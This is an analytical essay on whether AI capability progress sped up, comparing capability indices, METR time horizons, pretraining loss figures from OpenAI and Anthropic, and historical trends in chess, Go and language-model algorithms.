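Some developers have released similar models with and without reasoning training, which allows a more direct estimate of the jump. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI and V3 scored 133.1, a difference of 6.6 points, or about a year of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only 18% more computing power to train than V3. The reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored 5.7 points higher than the ordinary version from the same month. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking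 scored only one point higher than the ordinary version from the previous month. These comparisons are less controlled than Stockfish's test of NNUE, but the three differences average 4.4 points, close to the gap between the two lines.

The old trend's slope of six points a year is less certain than the jump, because it averages almost no progress in the first year and fast progress in the second. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the highest score was 126.5, by Claude 3 Opus. Over the next year, the top score among non-reasoning models rose 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5.

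A line through only the nine non-reasoning records from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by 10.8 points a year. It reaches 151 when extended to June 2026, which puts Claude Fable 5 about one year ahead of the line. By this measure, reasoning models would have raised the pace by about 30% instead of more than doubling it, and the jump would account for nearly half of the lead.

That steeper baseline is also uncertain, because the apparent stall may be partly measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, and the June version scored 121.9. If the March version's true score was near the bottom of its range, progress before 2024 was steadier than it appears from the scores.

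We also can't reliably tell whether language models without reasoning training would have stayed on the old trend of 11 points a year after early 2025 or slowed. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, and no leading developer has tried to set a record without reasoning training since then.

### Doubling times

METR's measure sped up by about the same factor as the ECI. The table gives doubling times from METR's reports and from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

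| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days, or 6.1 months | 3.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, for 2025 up to August | 135 days, or 4.4 months | 6.5 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The faster pace had not faded by late 2026, though some people expected it to fade as reinforcement learning took up more of developers' computing budgets. If the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, the slope on a logarithmic scale becomes 1.9 times as steep.

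The two METR figures come from different sets of tasks. METR (2026) introduced a new set in January 2026 but did not retest models from before 2023, so it could not compare growth rates over the whole period. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. But the estimates for 2024 and 2025 come from the original tasks and already show a faster pace.

The latest horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test was nearly saturated, and few tasks were long enough to tell the best models apart. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks.

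Errors in the human times matter less for the trend, because a mistake that affects all tasks equally changes every model's horizon by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several ways of allowing for such errors. A large systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

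ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, their faster work would have made the hardest tasks seem shorter than they would be for a typical expert. Time horizons would then have grown faster than METR estimated.

### Did the break come before o1?

Two of three estimates date the faster pace to several months before reasoning models arrived, which counts against the obvious explanation that reasoning models caused it. Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. An independent reanalysis of METR's time horizons fitted a bent line thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time. The median breakpoint was also in April 2024, and only 5% of the estimates were later than mid-May. Epoch AI used much the same data but put the break in the time horizon in October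 2024, a month after that release, with a speed-up of 40%.

Individual results help explain the earlier date. In Epoch AI's table of METR's original estimates, the longest time horizon was 8.6 minutes in November 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, raised it to 18.7 minutes in June 2024. In September the reasoning model o1-preview reached 22.2 minutes, only 19% longer, and the next month a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes. The time horizon was therefore already growing quickly before the first reasoning models arrived.

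Some of that growth may come from the way METR's scale works. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were about as difficult for the models as tasks that take 2 minutes. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

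The record passed through this easy stretch between March 2023 and late 2024, so a modest improvement in ability could have produced the large rise in mid-2024, which would make the break look earlier than it was. But the same effect cannot explain the pace since late 2024, when record-setting models passed the 30-minute mark. Beyond that mark, each doubling takes about as much improvement as the last.

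If progress really did speed up in early 2024, reinforcement learning could still be the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming, and some observers suspected that Anthropic had already trained it on problems with checkable answers, although it did not write out long reasoning. If so, the new training began to affect scores before any company released a reasoning model. Better selection of training data is another possible cause. The companies have published too little about their training to tell these explanations apart.

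The same independent reanalysis found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models also fit METR's data well. This is some evidence that reasoning caused the speedup, but reasoning models are mostly newer, so separate lines would usually fit well if progress sped up around when they arrived, whatever the cause. The comparisons of similar models are stronger evidence. They show that reasoning training raised scores by several points almost at once, but not how much of the steeper slope it caused.

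### A later speed-up at Anthropic

Progress in the capabilities of Anthropic's models appears to have sped up in late 2025, a year after OpenAI's. METR examined this acceleration for 11 weeks in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers studied results from released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

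METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

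METR thinks the main cause of the present speed-up is that Anthropic's own AI systems help its staff do research faster. It is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the speed-up. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about four-fifths of the present speed-up to AI assistance but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check this reasoning. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it found most informative before publication, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing material includes the reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI.

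Cotra also estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from better software and more computing power. If each used to contribute half and only software speeds up, software progress has to become three times as fast, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

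Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress depends on the square root of each. Labour would therefore have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's employees report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's figure, but people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence.

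In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and because its models then held most of the records, the overall trend sped up too. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. On this view, both companies gained from large-scale reasoning training, but Anthropic did so later. Nobody credited AI assistants with the 2024 acceleration, since the assistants were not yet good enough.

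The public ECI scores are consistent with much of this account. From February 2024 to September 2025, the best score of any Anthropic model rose by about 13 points a year. From then until June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the two speed-ups had separate causes that added to each other, growth in the best score from any developer might also have sped up twice. That score rose by about 13 points a year from the release of o1-mini to October 2025, then by 18 points a year until June 2026. But no model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5, and including those two months lowers the later rate to 14 points a year. It is hard to establish a second speed-up in the public scores from such a short period.

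Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, which is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation. That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 141.8, or 7.5 points more than Anthropic's best model four months earlier. Anthropic's scores then rose at a rate of only about nine points a year until September. The explanation still works if Anthropic did little reasoning training at first and much more later in the year.

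METR's finding about computing power is inconclusive, because Anthropic could have moved computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. The researchers saw internal figures for each kind of training, so they may have good grounds for rejecting this possibility, but the published version does not give any.

Part of the acceleration could also be a one-time jump. In the public scores, much of the acceleration depends on Claude Fable 5. If the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks earlier, the pace after September 2025 is 16 points a year instead of 22. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the new Mythos family of models and no other change of pace, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

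dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope also becomes 1.63 times as steep. This version needs less help from AI assistants than a full doubling would, though still a lot if they caused all of it.

More recent results show that Anthropic's faster pace has continued. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reported in December 2026 that an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on AECI, while the company's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. At the recent pace of 29 AECI points a year, that lead equals about three months of progress. The explanation from nostalgebraist predicts a steady fast pace. METR's explanation is also compatible with one, as long as growing help from AI only offsets the increasing difficulty of new discoveries.

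METR's explanation currently benefits from better access, while outsiders can test nostalgebraist's. The two disagree mainly about why the faster pace has lasted, and less about late 2025, when METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance were more important. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models improve, and other companies with similar models should speed up again. If the cause is a single delayed gain from reasoning training, each company's progress would more likely continue at a faster but steady rate.

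### Tasks that are easy to check

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it seems. Both measures rely heavily on programming, and the ECI also relies heavily on mathematics. Developers have aimed their reinforcement learning at these subjects because a computer can check the answers. Both measures could therefore rise faster even if models were improving no faster at other work, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

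METR has begun to test work that requires more judgement. For its November 2026 update, it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Performance inside technology companies also falls well short of what benchmark results suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

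Such comparisons are good evidence that a time horizon of many hours does not mean a model can do most jobs of that length. They provide little evidence about whether progress sped up in 2024, because models can be much worse at messy work than at benchmarks and still improve at both twice as fast as before. To test for a speed-up, researchers would need scores on judgement-based tasks for models from 2022 or 2023 onwards, tested under the same conditions. Neither METR's new tasks nor the companies' internal figures cover models that old. Pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, has been measured for longer and does not depend on checkable tasks, but it does not directly measure the effects of reasoning training.

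The case for a break in 2024 is therefore strong for programming and mathematics and much weaker for language models' abilities in general.

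## Did language models' prediction error stay on trend?

The ECI and time horizons measure finished models, after reinforcement learning, while pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before that stage. When transformers replaced recurrent networks as the standard design for language models, the benefit was small at first and grew with the size of training runs. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. It began to fall several times faster in early 2026, when capability scores showed no break in trend.

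### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

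Suppose a model gives the last three words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a loss of zero, but no model can do this with real text, because writers are never completely predictable.

Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2.15 in the example. A perplexity of 2.15 means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely words.

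Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding AI's advances. Loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But two losses are comparable only if both models predicted the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

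### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. By the end of a long passage, that memory may have lost details from the beginning. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduced this problem by learning what to keep and discard. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. It can also process all the tokens in a training passage at once, which makes much better use of graphics processors.

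A plain chart of the lowest loss each year would mix the effect of such designs with that of larger training budgets. To separate them, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a standard scaling law:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

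Here N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. The other letters are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues treated better algorithms as if they increased N and D by a fixed percentage each year.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of training text, so reductions in the two multiply. If better algorithms halved the model size needed every 18 months and the text needed every 16 months, the computation needed would halve about every 8.5 months. For the real models, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

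They estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 to 46. At one halving every 8.4 months, that equals 1.1 to 3.9 years of average progress. The low end is smaller than the jump from NNUE in chess, and the high end is close to AlphaGo's lead in Go. Larger training budgets reduced loss more over the period than better algorithms did, so a chart of loss alone might show little sign of the switch to transformers.

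This method cannot show whether the switch changed the pace of progress, because it assumes the pace was constant. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents, α and β, could vary, for example over time. Those versions predicted the data nearly as well as the preferred one, so the data are too noisy to distinguish a steady trend from a changing one.

### A gain that grew with scale

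The transformer's advantage may depend on the size of the training run. Many improvements do little in small runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. That factor grows by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. A company that adopted the design early would see almost no immediate improvement, but its models would then improve faster than before as it used more compute.

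Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern when they measured how loss falls with computation for LSTMs and transformers. Their results, extrapolated to a typical 2023 run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, imply that moving from LSTMs to an early transformer recipe reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. For a run of 10^16 operations, all algorithmic progress together could provide only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of better hardware.

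On a logarithmic scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at the 2023 budget. The other improvements together account for only about a factor of ten. Most of that came from the later finding that developers should train smaller models on more text.

How many years of progress the jump equals depends heavily on what rate counts as normal. At Ho's halving time, a factor of 352 equals nearly six years, but Ho's average includes the transformer's contribution. If the remaining factor of ten built up over about a decade, the computation needed would have halved only every three years without the transformer, and the same jump would equal about 25 years.

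That would easily pass AI Impacts' ten-year standard, but nobody could have observed such a jump when transformers first appeared, because training runs were far too small. The saving grew gradually as training runs got larger. The figure of 352 is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from extending a trend well beyond the experiments.

The years since 2019 allow a rough check because transformers remained the dominant design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because a fixed test of loss would have been unfair to models trained on different text.

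At the largest compute budget, better recipes reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data reduced it by a factor of 12. The recipes alone halved it about every three years, similar to the slow progress that Gundlach's figures imply between changes of design. With the data included, the halving time was about 13 months. These experiments used little computation and public methods, so they may miss improvements that matter only in large runs or that companies have kept secret.

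### OpenAI's record since GPT-3.5

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, hoping that companies would use the measure to agree on limits to development. A base model has been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

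*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Cotra and colleagues fitted a line with one bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line fell by 0.12 over the nine months to November. That drop would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate, so OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its old trend.

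This acceleration is surprising because scaling laws predict diminishing returns. Suppose a model's loss can fall by at most 0.5, and each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the reducible loss that remains. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.10, the second by 0.08 and the third by 0.064. If computing budgets grow at a steady rate, the trend line should gradually flatten. Growth in budgets or progress in methods must have sped up sharply in 2026, unless the earlier rate was unusually low.

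In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same prediction error (loss) as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss then began to fall with GPT-5.3.

The size of the acceleration depends considerably on the baseline. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. GPT-4.5 set a record of about 0.876 in February 2025, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). In a frontier series, the record fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, depending on which 2022 release of GPT-3.5 the series starts from. The later rate is three to four times as fast, which is at or just below the bottom of METR's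 range.

### Could the break be a measurement error?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI describes the test sample as small.

Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o having a larger vocabulary of tokens (the units into which a model divides text) than GPT-4. With a larger vocabulary, each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is equally good.

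If the new vocabulary needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4's loss would have been 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the small improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would become a substantial one. The earlier trend would be steeper by roughly 0.016 a year, and the acceleration in 2026 would shrink from about sevenfold to about fourfold. However, the vocabulary changed in 2024, so it could have hidden earlier progress but could not have caused the rapid fall in loss two years later.

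Ord also argues that recent models have trained more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's code without making them better predictors in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested something similar with models that anyone can download. He measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, correcting for differences in tokens. The three measures were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI's training data may have changed more than that of the models Ivanov tested.

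### Delayed work and unused computing power

In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong offers an ordinary explanation for the break. The contributor argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so research and computing power accumulated without affecting its models. Around March 2026, close to METR's date for the break, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

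The timing also fits this account. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, while outside observers usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI would have had time to solve its problems, apply the accumulated research, and then use its spare computing power for one or more larger runs. This explanation doesn't require a sudden improvement in research. gw calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

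OpenAI's figures give this account some support. The loss fell by about 0.15 after GPT-5.2, to 0.76, but roughly a fifth of that fall only brought OpenAI back to the level GPT-4.5 had reached in early 2025. If the record had kept falling by 0.04 to 0.05 a year after GPT-4.5, it would have reached between 0.79 and 0.81 by November 2026. The actual loss of 0.76 is six months to just over a year ahead of that trend. By this estimate, the rapid fall was mostly a return to trend after a long delay.

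But this calculation depends on the large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, just as estimates of AlexNet's lead depend on a single earlier interval. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the record fell by only 0.017 a year. At that rate, it would be about 0.85 in November 2026, which puts the actual result five years ahead. A delay explains why progress could be fast for a while, but the record is too short to show how fast it would have been without the delay.

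The main competing explanation is that research sped up, perhaps with help from AI. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, Tenobrus, who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently, and less comes from having more computing power. Better efficiency would lower loss without larger training budgets. This explanation is also compatible with gw's account, since two years of delayed research would include many efficiency improvements.

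OpenAI's outlook suggests that AI was not yet the main cause. Pachocki wrote that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to them. If so, AI's largest effect on pretraining was still to come when loss began to fall quickly.

The two explanations predict different results in 2027. If OpenAI has been drawing on a backlog of delayed research and spare computing power, loss should fall more slowly once that backlog is used up. If AI is speeding up research, the fast pace should last. OpenAI has an unreleased model with an even lower loss, which Cotra and colleagues show on their chart but leave out of their fit. One more model cannot show which explanation is right, because the backlog could take more than a year to clear.

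### Similar loss, very different scores

Anthropic responded in December 2026 with its own loss record and a comparison of loss with capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), its chief science officer Jared Kaplan explains that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage lists his examples, with scores on Anthropic's AECI scale:

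| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5, by comparison, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, a fall of 0.002 would add less than one point, so the other 21 or so points of o3's gain must have come from something other than pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning.

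These comparisons also help show whether reasoning training made the slope steeper as well as raising scores immediately, which the capability scores alone left open. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full o1, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher with almost no change in loss. The three Sonnets gained ten points in eight months, or 15 points a year, also at nearly constant loss. Much of the faster progress in this period therefore came from training after pretraining.

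Kaplan chose the examples to show the limits of loss as a measure, so they may exaggerate the usual difference. Ivanov made a more systematic estimate using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best scores among downloadable models rose by 13.3 points a year, so improvements that do not appear in loss accounted for about 52% of that rise.

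The remaining half presumably came from better pretraining. A much smaller share of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 came from pretraining, which again suggests that its pretraining had stalled. Ivanov warns that his result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

### Why capability scores did not bend in 2026

Loss and capability changed pace at different times, even within the same company. The dates for capability come from nostalgebraist and those for loss from METR:

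| Company | Capability scores sped up | Loss began to fall faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | During 2026, less clearly |

Part of the difference between the two companies comes from their earlier trends. According to Techkoll, METR notes that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so a similar pace afterwards would look like a smaller change for Anthropic. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

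The faster fall in Anthropic's loss is also relevant to the dispute about its capability scores. Nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic sped up because it began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. But Kaplan says large-scale reinforcement learning leaves loss almost unchanged. If Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, something else must also have improved, such as its pretraining methods or the size of its training runs.

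Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 suggests that a fall of 0.028 in loss adds ten points to the ECI. At that rate, OpenAI's fall of 0.12 after February 2026 should have added about 40 points in nine months, whereas the ECI had been rising by about 14 points a year. Two models are a poor basis for such a conversion, but even a quarter of that effect would have roughly doubled the usual rate.

METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI). Techkoll reports that METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a research note of 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they predict the next token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Capability tests let models write at length, so progress in the second ability can raise scores while loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities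 has varied among OpenAI's models over time.

On this explanation, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mostly because its models made better use of long reasoning. In 2026 the rise came more from better base models, and gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow down for the total to stay on trend. When a company moves its limited researchers and computing power from one kind of training to the other, gains from the first are likely to slow somewhat as gains from the second speed up.

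The note presents only a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving OpenAI's models the same problems with a strict limit on how much they can write. If it is right, the models' scores under that limit should rise little in 2024 and quickly in 2026.

The indices might also have failed to show a break for simpler reasons. The ECI trend tracks the best model from any company, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record in June 2026, so faster progress at OpenAI would not affect the trend until an OpenAI model took the lead. Few models have set records since February, so even a large change in slope would be hard to detect.

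### Two sources of progress in one line

These results are difficult to describe as a single trend in AI. A forecaster who used only OpenAI's loss would have concluded in late 2025 that progress had almost stopped, just after Epoch AI's measures had shown one of the fastest periods on record. In 2026, the same forecaster would have seen progress speed up sevenfold, but capability scores did not show the same acceleration.

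The ECI is closer to what most people mean by progress, because it measures what finished models can do. But its straight line since 2024 combines at least two sources of improvement that have changed pace separately. Extending that line assumes that when one slows, the other will make up the difference, as apparently happened at OpenAI. Two years of data is too little to show that this will keep happening.

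## Why do some trends hold through a change while others bend?

Capability scores stayed on trend in 2026 even though OpenAI's pretraining sped up, perhaps because gains from longer reasoning slowed at the same time. Offsetting changes like these are one of several possible explanations for a steady trend. Each explanation has to be consistent with progress speeding up in Go and image recognition but mostly not in chess.

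### Growth in computing power

A trend could outlast a method because it depends mainly on something else. Developers use more computing power almost every year, whichever technique they favour. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with performance in five fields:

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Yearly growth in computing power | Share of variation that computing power explains |
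|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts | error lower by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 51% | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 70% | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power brings roughly the same gain in performance, so performance rises in a straight line when computing power grows exponentially. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 rating points a year between 1957 and 2019. At 242 points per tenfold increase, 38% annual growth in computing power accounts for 34 of the 37.6 points.

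That probably overstates the effect of computing power. Software also improved over those decades, and the effects of two things that rose together are hard to separate. The engineers who planned Deep Blue's hardware expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in computing power, which would account for 28 points a year. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Their protein-folding result comes from only five programs, two of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, so some of the apparent effect of computing power may be due to a change of method.

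Growing inputs keep a trend line straight through a change of method only if the new method gains about as much from extra computing power as the old one did, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate. Both conditions roughly held in chess, but the first clearly failed in Go. AlphaGo's rating rose by 2,041 points in two years. At the usual 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that rise would have taken about 200 million times as much computing power, yet the last version played on a single computer.

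The second condition also failed in Go, because new methods changed how much people were willing to spend. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of Go hardware peaked twice, first in 2008, when MoGo's developers ran their Monte Carlo program on supercomputers, and again with AlphaGo.

Steady growth in computing can also make one invention look like many. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that a transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach one level of loss, but 29 times less to reach a lower one. The training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the transformer's advantage kept growing. An analyst who compared new models with LSTMs would have seen continual progress in algorithms even if nobody had invented anything else, but would have seen almost none by comparing the same models with an early transformer.

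### A line made of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a different reason for steady trends. In his account, each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off, and new technologies take over as old ones flatten. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes a description of this pattern as "a cascade of S-curves".

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose three methods each add up to 60 points to a score, with their fastest progress in years 4, 10 and 16:

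points from a method = 60 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − m) ÷ 2))

Here t is the year and m is the year of fastest progress.

| Year | First method | Second method | Third method | All three | Without the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 7 | 49 | 11 | 1 | 61 | 50 |
| 10 | 57 | 30 | 3 | 90 | 60 |
| 13 | 59 | 49 | 11 | 119 | 70 |
| 16 | 60 | 57 | 30 | 147 | 90 |
| 19 | 60 | 59 | 49 | 168 | 109 |
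| 22 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 177 | 117 |

From year 4 to year 16 the total rises by 9 or 10 points a year, although no single method improves steadily. Without the second method, the total would rise by only about 3.4 points a year between years 7 and 13, instead of nearly 10, and would recover once the third method began improving quickly. Even with all three methods, the total levels off after year 16 because no fourth method follows.

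The example is steady only because the methods arrive at even intervals and contribute equally, and neither is guaranteed. Go programs went through something like the missing curve between 2012 and 2015, when progress from Monte Carlo search had slowed and neural networks had not yet reached the strongest programs.

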